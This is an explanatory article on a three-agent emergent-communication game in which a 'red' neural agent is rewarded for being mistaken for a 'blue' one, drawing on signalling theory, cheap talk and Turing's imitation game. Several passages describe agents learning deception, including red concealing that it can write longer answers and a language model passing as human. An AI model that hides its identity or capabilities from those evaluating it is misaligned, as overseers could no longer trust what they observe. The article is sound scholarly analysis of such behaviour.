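# Communication between trained agents when one gains by hiding its identity

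## A game of three agents in which one hides its type

In an identification game, one player must tell from messages alone which type of player sent them. The best-known example is the British mathematician Alan Turing's imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two unseen parties and has to say which is which. Economists study the related signalling game, in which, for example, an employer tries to infer a job applicant's private information from what the applicant does. Machine learning researchers began studying such games in large numbers only after 2016, by letting neural networks exchange strings of symbols and rewarding them for what the exchange achieved.

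In *Seq2Seq Mimic Games*, Leni, Levine and Quigley (2018) drew on all of this work for a game between three neural networks, or agents, that start with no language. One agent gains when the interrogator mistakes it for another.

### The rules

Two of the agents are senders, one blue and one red. The colour is the sender's type, a fixed label that the third agent, the interrogator, cannot see. The interrogator may ask a question and must then name each sender's type. All messages are strings of symbols from an alphabet fixed in advance, which includes one symbol used only to mark the end of a message.

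In each round, the interrogator sends one question to both senders, and each sender writes one answer. The interrogator receives the answers without names, assigns a type to each, and earns a reward for getting the types right. The blue agent earns a reward when the interrogator labels its answer as blue, and the red agent earns one when the interrogator mislabels its answer as blue. Afterwards, all three agents receive the full record of the round (messages, true senders, verdicts and rewards) and train on it.

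The interrogator labels each answer separately, so it can label both blue or both red. The formulas Leni and colleagues use to train the agents also treat each message separately.

In an invented example round, the alphabet contains A, B and the end mark, which is left out here. The interrogator sends BA to both senders. Blue answers ABB and red answers AB. If every reward counts as one point, the four possible verdicts result in scores as follows.

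| Label on blue's answer (ABB) | Label on red's answer (AB) | Interrogator | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | red | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| blue | blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red | red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| red | blue | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Blue and the interrogator share an interest in the label on blue's answer, because both gain a point if it is right. The label on red's answer only moves a point between red and the interrogator. Under the payoffs in the table, red's success never takes a point from blue, although Leni and colleagues describe the two senders as adversaries.

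Red can lower blue's score by making it harder for the interrogator to tell them apart. Suppose red sees the record of the round and starts to answer ABB as well. The interrogator can't distinguish the two answers, so it labels ABB blue with some probability *q*. Blue and red then each score *q* points on average. The interrogator averages *q* points for blue's answer and 1 − *q* for red's, a total of 1 whatever *q* is, so it does as well by calling everything blue as by flipping a coin. Blue could have scored a full point if its answers had differed from red's, so red's copying lowers blue's expected score by 1 − *q*.

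Disclosure after each round gives red a new sample of blue's writing to copy and gives the interrogator the correct labels to train on. It also makes the outcome in the bottom row of the table hard for red to sustain. If the interrogator kept mistaking each type for the other, it would soon learn from the disclosed labels to swap its answers, and it would score 2.

### Types, talk and equilibria

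Most of the vocabulary for such games comes from economics. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes the basic signalling game, in which a sender has a type and the receiver knows only the prior probability of each possible type. The sender chooses a signal, the receiver sees it and acts, and the payoffs follow. The mimic game adds a second sender, an opening question and many repetitions. Every round has one sender of each colour, so an answer picked at random has an even chance of being blue's.

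Whether the signal costs anything matters a great deal. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Cheap talk can still move payoffs, because listeners respond to it; Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, insist only that it has no direct effect on them. By the bare rules, messages in the mimic game fit this definition. No symbol has a price, no answer commits its sender to anything, and the interrogator cannot check who wrote what until it has given its verdict. (A cap on the length of one sender's answers changes the picture, because then there are strings that one type cannot write. Leni and colleagues impose such caps in some of their experiments.)

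Words in a cheap-talk game need not have their dictionary meanings, or any meaning at all. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, a job applicant could say "swordfish" to convey high ability and "sauerkraut" to convey low ability, as long as the employer understood the code. People rarely talk like that because they already share a language and start from its usual meanings. Untrained neural agents have no usual meanings to start from. When they develop a use of symbols through reward alone, it is called emergent communication. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) gives the criterion that the symbols have no semantics or rules of usage at the beginning. In the first round of the mimic game, then, red could not claim to be blue, because no string has that meaning yet. ABB becomes "blue's answer" only once the interrogator has learned to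 label it that way.

The agents that read and write these strings are sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that take in one string of symbols and put out another. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built theirs to translate English into French. One network reads the input symbol by symbol and condenses it into a list of numbers of fixed length, *v*. A second network writes the output from *v*, one symbol at a time, and each choice depends on *v* and on what it has already written:

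p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | v) · p(y₂ | v, y₁) · … · p(y_T | v, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

"Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" gives a small illustration in which the model reads ABC, writes WXYZ, produces the end symbol and stops. Because the end symbol is an output like any other, training can change the length of an answer, and in the mimic game length can reveal a sender's identity. The translation model learned from 12 million sentence pairs, each with a correct French version, whereas the mimic game has no correct answers and its agents can learn only from the interrogator's verdicts.

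An equilibrium is a state in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In a separating equilibrium, by Sobel's definition, different types send different signals, and the receiver can infer the type completely. In a pooling equilibrium all types send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing from it. There is plenty of room in between. If blue answers a given question with the string *m* at frequency *b* and red does so at frequency *r*, Bayes' rule puts the chance that *m* came from blue at

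b / (b + r)

given even odds beforehand. Let blue answer ABB in 80% of rounds and AB in the rest, and let red do the reverse. Then an ABB is blue's with probability 0.8, and an interrogator that always labels ABB blue and AB red will be right 80% of the time. Its distinguishing advantage, meaning its rate of correct answers minus the one half that guessing would give, is 0.3. Full separation would bring the advantage to 0.5 and pooling would bring it to zero.

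Leni and colleagues use "pooling" and "separating" more loosely. They call an outcome pooling when the interrogator cannot extract enough information from the messages to identify the sources, and separating when the messages carry enough for it to do so. This is sensible for an experiment, because two networks will hardly ever write exactly the same thing. But it makes the outcome depend on the interrogator as well as on the senders. A weak interrogator could fail to use a clear difference between the messages, and the result would count as pooling.

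### What comes from Turing

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, first described a game played by three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in a separate room from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and reads their typed answers. The interrogator must finally declare either that X is A and Y is B, or the reverse. The man tries to cause the wrong identification, and may describe a woman's haircut when asked about his hair. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought truthful answers were probably her best strategy. She can say that she is the woman, but this doesn't help, "as the man can make similar remarks". Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

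Turing's remark about the woman's protests was already about cheap talk, although he expressly declined to go into the theory of the game. He also saw that limits of ability can expose an imitator. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. But a digital computer with enough storage and speed could be programmed to imitate another machine that, like itself, moves between a finite number of distinct states, so well that no interrogator could tell the two apart. Leni and colleagues keep the three parties, the anonymity and the written answers, and vary similar limits, on message length and network size, between experiments.

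The game also differs a good deal from Turing's in what the players know at the start. Turing's players know English and roughly what men, women and machines can do. The neural agents have no prior training, and nobody tells them their own limits or those of the others. If blue can write longer strings than red, for example, the agents have to discover this from the record of play.

The verdict also differs from the one in Turing's game, where the interrogator makes one forced choice, so one hidden party wins only if the other loses. The modern experiments with people and language models keep this feature. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a program side by side. They picked GPT-4.5, with instructions to play a certain persona, as the human in 73% of games, and therefore picked the actual human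 in 27%. If a red agent in the mimic game collected blue labels 73% of the time, blue could still be collecting them 20% of the time or 100%.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) put the interrogator and the real person on one team, in a version of Turing's game where the impersonator imitates a particular person whom the interrogator knows. In their study with human players, a correct guess paid the interrogator and the real person $5 each, and a wrong guess paid the impersonator $10, so the prize was always $10 in total. They see this as the incentive structure of Turing's own game. Blue and the interrogator are not on one team in the mimic game, where the total is 3 points when the interrogator recognises blue's answer and 1 point when it does not. Blue also has no stake in the label on red's answer, so it gains from helping the interrogator catch red only to the extent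 that this makes its own answers easier to recognise.

### Hiding from a listener, and hiding a message

Most research on emergent communication studies agents with no conflict of interest. The standard task is the referential game, and *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) trains neural networks on a simple version of it. The program draws two images and marks one as the target. The sender sees both images, is told which is the target, and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver sees the symbol and the two images in random order, then picks an image. Both agents receive 1 if it picks the target and 0 otherwise. After 50,000 training games, pairs of agents succeeded in 99% or 100% of test games in every configuration.

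Some senders used only two symbols for pictures of 463 different concepts. When Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the experiment in 2018, the trained agents did nearly as well on blobs of random noise as on pictures. Lazaridou and Baroni take this as a sign that the code described shallow visual properties and had no words for things like dogs or cars. Agents develop whatever code earns the reward, so there is no reason to expect blue and red to mean more than the reward requires.

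Variants of the referential game dominate the field. *ELCC* (2024), a collection of texts produced by artificial agents, counts 43 papers that use one, after a search that did not try to be exhaustive. In *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) found that most let the agents share their reward fully and only one studied agents in full competition. They suspect that full competition is rare because it makes deceptive language the only kind worth using, so no language is likely to form. The mimic game avoids this problem at least in part. When blue answers, blue and the interrogator are in much the same position as the sender and receiver of a referential game. Both benefit from a code that works, although red also benefits by using the same code.

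Red's task is easy to confuse with secret writing, which trained networks can also learn. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (Abadi and Andersen, 2016), a network named Alice encrypts a message for a network named Bob, which shares a key with Alice, while a third network, Eve, intercepts the encrypted message and tries to reconstruct the original. Training lowers Bob's error and keeps Eve's close to that of guessing. It does not maximize Eve's error, because if Eve got every bit wrong, it could recover the message by flipping them all, much like the interrogator in the bottom row of the table. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) adopts a similarly structured task, *Covert Communication*, from earlier work. A speaker and a listener share a key, and their reward is the difference between how well the listener and an adversary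 decode the message.

In both cases everyone may know who is speaking, and even that the message is in code. Abadi and Andersen say that an encrypted message may be obviously marked as encrypted. Red, by contrast, has no message to protect, no key and no partner. Everyone can read its answers, as long as they do not reveal their source.

The encryption game is closer to the mimic game if Eve has a different task. Abadi and Andersen mention that she could be asked to tell apart the encrypted versions of two known messages, which is nearly the interrogator's task, with two messages in place of two senders. But Alice writes both encrypted texts and wants them to look alike, whereas in the mimic game red writes only its own answers. Blue writes the others, and it has a reason to write something else whenever red's copying makes blue lose labels.

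## What game theory predicts about hiding and revealing a type

Whether blue can find an answer that red won't copy depends on what red can write and what it would lose by writing it. Suppose blue answers ABB, red answers AB, and the interrogator labels both correctly. Red scores nothing but would score a point by switching to ABB, so this separating outcome is not an equilibrium. The same is true of any separating outcome in which red can gain by copying blue's answer.

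This mimicry argument needs five assumptions:

- Red can write every string that blue can.
- Copying costs red less than a blue label is worth.
- Red and blue gain from the same verdict.
- Red can find out which strings earn that verdict.
- The interrogator judges each answer on its own, without comparing it to the other one.

Red can see from the record of past rounds which strings work. Leni and colleagues train both senders toward the same goal, a verdict of blue on their own message. Sobel gives the general result that if every type ranks the receiver's actions in the same order, cheap talk cannot change what the receiver does, because any type whose message led to a worse action would send a different message.

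Blue and red can pool on more than one string, but both must use each string with the same frequency. For example, both could answer ABB half the time and AB the other half. The frequencies must match because, in equilibrium, each sender uses only the strings most likely to be labeled blue, so all strings in use must be equally likely to get that label. If blue used one string more often than red did, the interrogator would always label it blue, and every other string in use would have to be labeled blue too. But each sender's frequencies add up to one, so red would use some other string more often than blue did, and the interrogator would do better to label that string red.

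In *Lecture 4*, part of a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller earns the same from either sale, so it has no reason to lie about which good is better, and an honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A sender in the mimic game can't make such a comparison, because there are only two verdicts and it has only one to argue for.

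Pooling can also arise without mimicry. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages are unrelated to the sender's type and the receiver ignores them. This holds even if the two have identical interests, because the sender gains nothing by speaking clearly to a receiver who isn't listening, and the receiver gains nothing by listening to noise. Untrained networks start close to this state. If an experiment ends in pooling, red may have learned to copy blue, or blue may never have developed informative messages for red to copy.

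### Answers that red cannot write or cannot afford

The simplest way for blue to separate is to write something that red can't. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove a certain level of skill by playing but can't prove a lack of it, since a good pianist can play badly. The same asymmetry applies to strings. If blue can write longer answers than red, one long answer identifies it, and the interrogator can take any short one for red's. If red can write longer answers than blue, it can hide by keeping them short. The effects of the length caps that Leni and colleagues imposed were consistent with this.

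Blue can also separate itself from red with an answer that red could write, but only by giving up more than it would gain. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how this works with a numerical example. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Education costs the less able workers 1 per unit and the more able ones 0.5, and it does not make them more productive. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else.

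| Worker | Net pay with no education | Net pay with 1.5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Less able (worth 1) | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| More able (worth 2) | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 |

Only the more able workers study, so the employer's belief about education is correct and the arrangement is stable. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would work. With a threshold of 0.8, the less able would earn 1.2 by studying, so they would study too. With a threshold of 2.5, even the more able would be better off without education. If education cost both groups the same, employers could not infer ability from it in equilibrium.

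The signal can be wasteful. If half the workers are of each kind and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone 1.5, which is more than either group ends up with in the table.

In the mimic game a blue label is worth one point, so blue can separate from red if there is a string whose use deducts less than a point from blue and more than a point from red. Spence points out that if education came only in blocks of 1 and 3 units, one unit would not set able workers apart and three would cost them too much, even though education costs them less than it costs other workers. Strings of symbols also come in discrete steps, and under the mimic game's basic rules, no points are deducted for sending any of them.

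The biologist Amotz Zahavi independently applied the same idea to animals in 1975. In Sobel's description of this handicap principle, a strong deer grows extra-large antlers to show potential mates that it can survive with them. The main objection, reported by Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014) in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, is that experiments and field studies generally find signal costs too low to keep signals honest in this way. These findings don't refute every version of the principle. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) note in *Common Interest and Signaling Games* that in some models the costs have to apply only when the population is out of equilibrium. Cheating would then be costly even though observers would rarely see any animal bear the cost.

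Huttegger and colleagues suggest another explanation for low costs, a hybrid equilibrium in which signals are only partly reliable. In a hypothetical variant of the mimic game, there are two reds for every blue, and answering ABB costs red half a point and blue nothing. Blue always answers ABB, and red does so half the time, so an ABB is equally likely to come from either type. If the interrogator labels it blue half the time, copying earns red exactly what it costs. The interrogator still learns something, because any other answer must come from red. In the simulations that Huttegger and colleagues describe, a sizable share of starting points led to hybrid equilibria, and surprisingly few led to full separation.

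This mixture is not an equilibrium when there are equal numbers of blue and red, as in the actual mimic game. If red copied only some of the time, ABB would come from blue more often than from red, the interrogator would always label it blue, and red would gain by copying every time. So a penalty slightly too small to stop red from copying does not change the equilibrium.

### The best an interrogator can do

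Trained senders will rarely separate or pool completely. For anything in between, there is a simple upper limit on the interrogator's accuracy. Let blue write the string *m* with frequency b(m) and red with frequency r(m). An answer picked at random is blue's *m* with probability b(m)/2 and red's *m* with probability r(m)/2. The interrogator does best by naming whichever sender writes *m* more often, so its accuracy over all strings is

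best accuracy = ½ Σ max(b(m), r(m))

The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them. Since b and r each add up to 1, this becomes

best accuracy = ½ + ½ D, where D = ½ Σ |b(m) − r(m)|

D is the total variation distance between the two senders' message distributions. It is 0 if both senders use each string at the same rate and 1 if they have no strings in common. The best interrogator's accuracy is D/2 higher than guessing.

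Suppose blue sends *x* 90% of the time and *y* 10%, while red sends *x* 60% and *y* 40%. Their probabilities differ by 0.3 on each string, so D, which is half the sum of these differences, is 0.3, and the best accuracy is 65%. The interrogator achieves this by labelling every *x* blue and every *y* red, which is right for 90% of blue's answers and 40% of red's.

An interrogator that hasn't yet learned these frequencies will do worse. Reading several answers from the same sender would raise the limit, to about 76% in this example with three independent answers. However, the mimic game allows only one answer per sender in each round, and the answers are anonymous again in the next round.

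A probe can raise the limit only by increasing D. A question that made blue answer *x* 90% of the time and red only 20% would give a D of 0.7 and a best accuracy of 85%. A question that made blue answer *y* 90% of the time and red 60% would change both senders' answers a great deal, but D would still be 0.3, so the interrogator would gain nothing by asking it.

Asking questions does not get around the mimicry argument either, because red sees the question and can copy blue's usual answer. A question is useful when red copies blue's answer badly, either because the answer is beyond its abilities or because it has had no practice. Suppose blue has a distinct answer to each of 100 questions, and red has learned 50 of them and gives recognisably wrong answers to the rest. An interrogator that picks questions at random will identify the agent correctly 75% of the time on average. If it always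 asked one of the 50 that red hasn't learned, it would be right every time, but only until red learned the answer from the record.

### How opposed red and blue are

How much blue can gain from separating depends on its score under pooling, which depends on the verdicts available to the interrogator. If both senders write exactly the same thing, the average scores are as follows.

| Interrogator's policy | Interrogator | Blue | Red |
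|---|---|---|---|
| Labels each answer separately, always "blue" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labels each answer separately, by coin flip | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Labels each answer separately, always "red" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Must name one of each, by coin flip | 1 | ½ | ½ |

If the interrogator always says "blue", both senders get their full reward, so red's mimicry doesn't hurt blue and blue would gain nothing by standing out. If the interrogator always says "red", blue loses everything. The interrogator scores 1 either way, so equilibrium analysis alone cannot predict which policy it will settle on, or how strong blue's incentive to stand out will be.

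When red and blue answer under separate labels, the interrogator is in effect playing two games at once, one of pure conflict with red and one of pure common interest with blue, without knowing which agent gave which answer.

If the interrogator has to name one of each, as in Turing's game, it can no longer satisfy both red and blue, so their interests conflict directly. Blue always prefers separation, which raises its expected score from 1/2 to 1.

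In a case between these two, the interrogator compares the two answers before labelling them but may still call both red. Wolitzky describes how a receiver with two informed senders can sometimes get the truth from both by responding to any disagreement with an action that neither likes. In the mimic game, labelling both players red is such an action, and it supports a separating equilibrium using only cheap talk. Blue answers ABB, red answers AB, and the interrogator labels both red if it receives two ABBs. Red then gains nothing by copying blue, and carrying out the threat doesn't lower the interrogator's score, which is 1 on identical answers whatever it does.

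It is fragile, though, because Red doesn't lose anything by copying either, and once Red copies regularly, the interrogator has no particular reason to keep punishing both senders. The interrogator that Leni and colleagues trained could not have used this strategy, because it judges each message without seeing the other.

### Partly shared interests

The classic analysis of talk between parties who agree only in part is by Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An informed sender advises a receiver, and both want the receiver's action to rise with the true state of the world, but the sender would always like it to be somewhat higher. They showed that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Communication is more informative, in a sense they make precise, when preferences are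 more similar. (Kono and Kandori (2019), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and repaired the proof.)

In a simple version that Wolitzky works through, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants to choose that number, and the sender wants a choice that is higher by *b*. Each interval must then be 4*b* longer than the previous one. If *b* is 0.1, there can be two intervals, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The receiver chooses 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high". When the truth is exactly 0.3, the sender would like 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so it has no reason to misreport. If *b* is 0.05, there can be three intervals. If *b* is 0.25 or more, only babbling is possible.

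This kind of compromise works because a sender who exaggerates too much gets a higher action than even it wants. Exaggeration can't backfire on red in this way, because red always does best when the interrogator is certain that it is blue. Red therefore has no vague but honest statement to fall back on.

Martínez and Godfrey-Smith tested the link between common interest and communication in a much wider range of games. Their measure, C, compares how the sender and the receiver rank the possible acts in each state, and runs from 0 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. At each of ten levels of C, they generated 1,500 random cheap-talk games with three states, three messages and three acts, and simulated each from 1,000 random starting points. The sender and receiver populations evolved under the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies that earn more than average become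 more common. The share of runs that ended with some communication rose steadily with C.

In the mimic game, a sender drawn at random agrees with the interrogator if it is blue and disagrees if it is red, so C is 0.5. Even so, no equilibrium has any communication when messages are free and verdicts are separate. C doesn't measure whether the sender wants different acts in different states, and the sender in the mimic game wants the same act in every state. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith found the same gap in 165 games with C = 1 where communication never evolved. In all of them, one act was best in every state, so the receiver had no use for messages.

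### Why learning agents may not reach the predicted equilibrium

The example with *x* and *y* shows how agents that learn by trial and error may never reach an equilibrium. The interrogator starts by labelling *x* blue and *y* red. Red does best to send *x* every time, which lowers the interrogator's accuracy from 65% to 45%, worse than guessing. But red now sends *x* more often than blue does, so the interrogator can raise its accuracy to 55% by swapping its labels.

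After the swap, both senders do better with *y*. If they both switch completely and at the same time, they pool on *y*, as the equilibrium analysis predicts. If red adjusts faster than blue, *x* indicates blue again, the interrogator swaps back, and the cycle continues.

Martínez and Godfrey-Smith observed such chases in their simulations. At C = 0, where the sender and the receiver have exactly reversed preferences, about 2% of runs still had communication at the end, and none of these was settling into an equilibrium. In one game, the information the receiver's acts carried about the state kept cycling between 0.67 and 0.69 bits, out of a possible 1.58. The receiver began to exploit what the messages revealed, the sender then changed its use of them to exploit the receiver's new habits, and so on. Other runs looked chaotic.

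Elliott Wagner had reported something similar in 2012 for a game of total conflict, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. According to a summary by Huttegger and colleagues, including Wagner, no signalling equilibrium is possible in that game. But under the replicator dynamics, the populations can keep changing without ever repeating themselves, moving around what is called a strange attractor. The amount of information their signals carry varies as they move.

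This result may not carry over to neural networks. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith repeated their simulations with mutation, so that every strategy kept reappearing at some rate, communication at C = 0 disappeared in every run. In one of the chaotic games, perfect signalling also depended on strategies recovering from frequencies below one in ten billion. Neural senders that choose their symbols partly at random keep trying alternatives, which is rather like mutation. The simulations with mutation may therefore be the better guide to how they behave.

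Huttegger and colleagues describe another way behaviour can depart from equilibrium, in a game that looks a lot like red's situation. The sender always wants the act "high", the receiver wants "high" only when the state is high, signalling doesn't lower the sender's payoff, and the only equilibria are pooling ones. But in a small population with strong selection and very rare mutations, individuals spent 57% of the time signalling perfectly and only 19% in equilibrium. This happened because moving from pooling to honest signalling raises the sender's average payoff from 0.48 to 0.88 and the receiver's from 0.6 to 1, while cheating after that adds only another 0.12 to the sender's. Honest signalling therefore spreads more easily than cheating, although the effect shrinks as the population grows.

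Red has much less reason to be honest. It scores nothing when the interrogator recognises it, so it does not benefit from a clear code. The members of that population also took turns as sender and receiver, while red's role is fixed. In both cases, though, the time agents spend in a state depends on how easily they enter and leave it, which a list of equilibria does not show.

If trained agents keep adapting to each other, the interrogator's accuracy at the end of training may be 45% or 55% depending on which agent moved last. A single measurement near 50% could therefore come from stable pooling or from the middle of a cycle. Measuring accuracy and the frequency of each string over many rounds would distinguish the two.

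## The experiment with sequence-to-sequence agents

Leni and colleagues ran the mimic game in seven configurations, and the interrogator learned to tell blue from red in two of them. In one, blue could write longer answers than red, so theory predicts the interrogator's success. In the other, red's network was half the size of blue's, and the interrogator succeeded in a way the experimenters had not expected. Explaining that case requires some detail about how the agents are built and what each part of them learns.

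### How the agents read and write

Every agent has an actor, which writes its messages, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each possible next symbol will bring. The actor is a sequence-to-sequence model, with an encoder that reads and a decoder that writes. Both are gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of network that keeps a short list of numbers, its hidden units, and revises it after every symbol. Each revised number is a weighted average of the old number and a proposed replacement. The network recalculates the weights at every step, so it can keep some information for a long time while overwriting the rest.

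The agents are tiny networks with 4, 8 or 16 hidden units. A GRU has three sets of weights that link its hidden units to one another, so these agents have 48, 192 or 768 such weights.

Unlike the early translation model, these agents also have a simple attention mechanism, which lets the decoder use all the lists that the encoder produced along the way, and different ones for different symbols. The decoder ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. The sender draws each symbol from these probabilities until it draws the end mark or reaches its length limit.

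The interrogator has one encoder and two output branches: a decoder that writes the question, and a discriminator that reads an answer and gives the probability that blue wrote it. To produce a question, the interrogator reads a single end mark, the same in every round. The previous round can therefore affect the question only if training has changed the interrogator's weights since then. Any other variety in the questions has to come from the random draw of symbols.

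Why have critics at all, when the discriminator already knows which answers look blue? Neural networks normally learn by working backwards from an error to the small changes that would reduce it. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces images, another tries to tell them from real photographs, and the second network's calculations show the first how to shift each pixel to look slightly more convincing. A symbol can't shift slightly. The sender writes A or it writes B, and the backward calculation breaks off at that choice. A critic gets around the problem by attaching a number to each option. (There is another difference from a GAN that imitates photographs: the photographs stay the same during training, whereas blue keeps learning.)

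### What the critics learn

In each iteration, the program plays a batch of complete rounds and records the questions, answers, true senders and verdicts. The critics and the discriminator train on this record first. Then the actors train on the values from their critics.

All the networks in the first stage learn by lowering the same kind of loss, the binary cross-entropy

H(x, y) = −[y log x + (1 − y) log(1 − x)]

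where *x* is the network's estimate and *y* is a target of 0 or 1. With natural logarithms, an estimate of 0.7 costs 0.36 if the target turns out to be 1, and 1.20 if it turns out to be 0. Over many examples, the average loss is lowest when the estimate equals the share of cases in which the target was 1.

A critic reads the question followed by the answer, and pays this loss at every symbol. For a sender's critic and an answer with symbols m₁, m₂ and so on, the total is

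Σₖ H(Q(m₁…mₖ₋₁, mₖ), y)

where Q is the critic's value for writing mₖ after everything before it, and *y* is 1 if the interrogator labelled the finished answer blue. So each symbol in a successful answer gets the same credit, and the differences come from comparing answers. Suppose the record holds equal numbers of AB, always labelled red, and ABB, always labelled blue. The best estimate for an opening A is then 0.5, since half of the answers that begin with A succeeded. After AB, the best estimate is 1 for another B and 0 for the end mark.

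The targets of the four kinds of network are as follows.

| Network | When it pays the loss | Target is 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's critic | at every symbol | the interrogator labelled the answer blue |
| Red's critic | at every symbol | the interrogator labelled the answer blue |
| Interrogator's critic | at every symbol | the interrogator's label was correct |
| Discriminator | once, on the complete message | blue wrote the answer |

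Red's critic and blue's critic have the same target, the chance that the interrogator will label a given string blue. Neither loss contains the sender's own type, and no term rewards red for giving the interrogator a false belief or blue for differing from red. The record is public, so each critic can also train on the other sender's answers. Given the same data, both critics end up with the same estimates, and both actors adjust their writing to raise the chance of a blue label. Their answers can stay different only if the senders have different limits or, for a while, different random starting weights.

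This is also how red can learn to imitate blue without being told to. If blue's ABB keeps earning blue labels, red's critic will assign ABB a high value before red has ever written it. But the shared record can mislead red when blue can write longer answers than red can. Red's critic then assigns a high value to the opening symbols of blue's long answers, although red can't finish them.

The last row of the table departs from the published formula because the notation there is loose. As printed, the discriminator's target is 1 when its verdict was correct and 0 when it was wrong. But in their diagram of the agents, Leni and colleagues give the discriminator's output as the probability that the message is blue's. With that output, the printed target would train the discriminator in the wrong direction whenever the verdict was red. If the interrogator correctly labelled one of red's answers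 red, the target would be 1, and training would make the discriminator more confident that the answer was blue's. If it wrongly labelled one of blue's answers red, the target would be 0, and training would make that mistake worse. The experimenters presumably used the true sender as the target, since their interrogator did learn.

A smaller oddity is that, according to the paper, the critics also end in a softmax. If that softmax runs across the possible next symbols, their values must add up to 1, so a critic could not rate two symbols at 0.8 each, even when both nearly always lead to a blue label. The loss requires a separate estimate for each symbol, and the following example assumes the critics give one.

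### One update, worked through

Suppose red has written AB and can continue with A, B or the end mark. Its actor gives these options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its critic values them at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. The expected reward is each probability times its value, added up:

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.41

Training changes the actor to raise this number. The softmax computes the probabilities from scores. The slope of the expected reward with respect to a symbol's score is the symbol's probability times its value minus 0.41, that is, probability × (value − 0.41). The table shows the result of one plain step of size 1 along that slope.

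| Next symbol | Probability before | Critic's value | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | −0.105 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.7 | +0.087 | 0.33 |
| end mark | 0.20 | 0.5 | +0.018 | 0.21 |

B's probability rises the most, and the end mark's rises a little because its value is also above average. A's probability falls, though A is still the most likely choice. The expected reward rises to about 0.43.

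If the critic's values stayed fixed, repeated updates would move the probability of B towards 1 and the expected reward towards 0.7. The expected reward is a weighted average of the values, so no mixture of symbols can beat the best single one, and the published objective contains no bonus for variety. Unless the values change, every actor therefore drifts towards writing one fixed string, and the interrogator drifts towards asking one fixed question.

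In practice, the update changes the network's weights, and the same weights produce every symbol of every answer, so it can't adjust these three scores alone. A change that makes B more likely after AB may also make B more likely in places where it does harm. The fewer weights a network has, the harder it is to fix one response without disturbing another.

### The seven results

The interrogator has 8 hidden units in every configuration. Leni and colleagues turned questioning off in the first three by limiting questions to zero symbols, and allowed questions in the other four.

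| Questions | Blue's units | Blue's longest answer | Red's units | Red's longest answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | pooling |
| no | 8 | 6 | 8 | 5 | separating |
| no | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6 | pooling |
| yes | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | separating |
| yes | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | pooling |
| yes | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | pooling |
| yes | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | pooling |

Leni and colleagues included the identical agents to check basic behaviour, and write that the interrogator has no chance of telling them apart. That is a little too strong, because networks with identical settings normally start from different random weights. At first they write different strings with different frequencies, and a discriminator could learn to use those differences. The mimicry argument still predicts pooling in the long run, since red can write anything that blue can.

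The two configurations with unequal length limits are more informative when compared with each other. Suppose the alphabet has nine letters and an end mark (the paper does not give the real number), and an untrained sender picks each of the ten with equal probability. A sender allowed six letters will then use all six in 0.9⁶, or 53%, of its answers. If the other sender has to stop at five, an interrogator that looks for a sixth letter will be right about 77% of the time before training, whichever sender has the longer limit. After training, the interrogator could still identify the senders when blue had the longer limit, but not when red had it.

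For the advantage to disappear, red would have had to nearly stop writing the sixth symbol. Leni and colleagues interpret the result this way, saying that it is in red's best interest to hide that it can write more. This is the paper's best evidence that reward taught red to conceal something. In the mirror-image result, blue had less to learn, because an untrained blue would already reveal its identity about half the time and only had to do so more often.

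The length limits that the paper calls handicaps don't fit Zahavi's sense of the term, because blue loses nothing by writing a sixth symbol, which red is unable to write.

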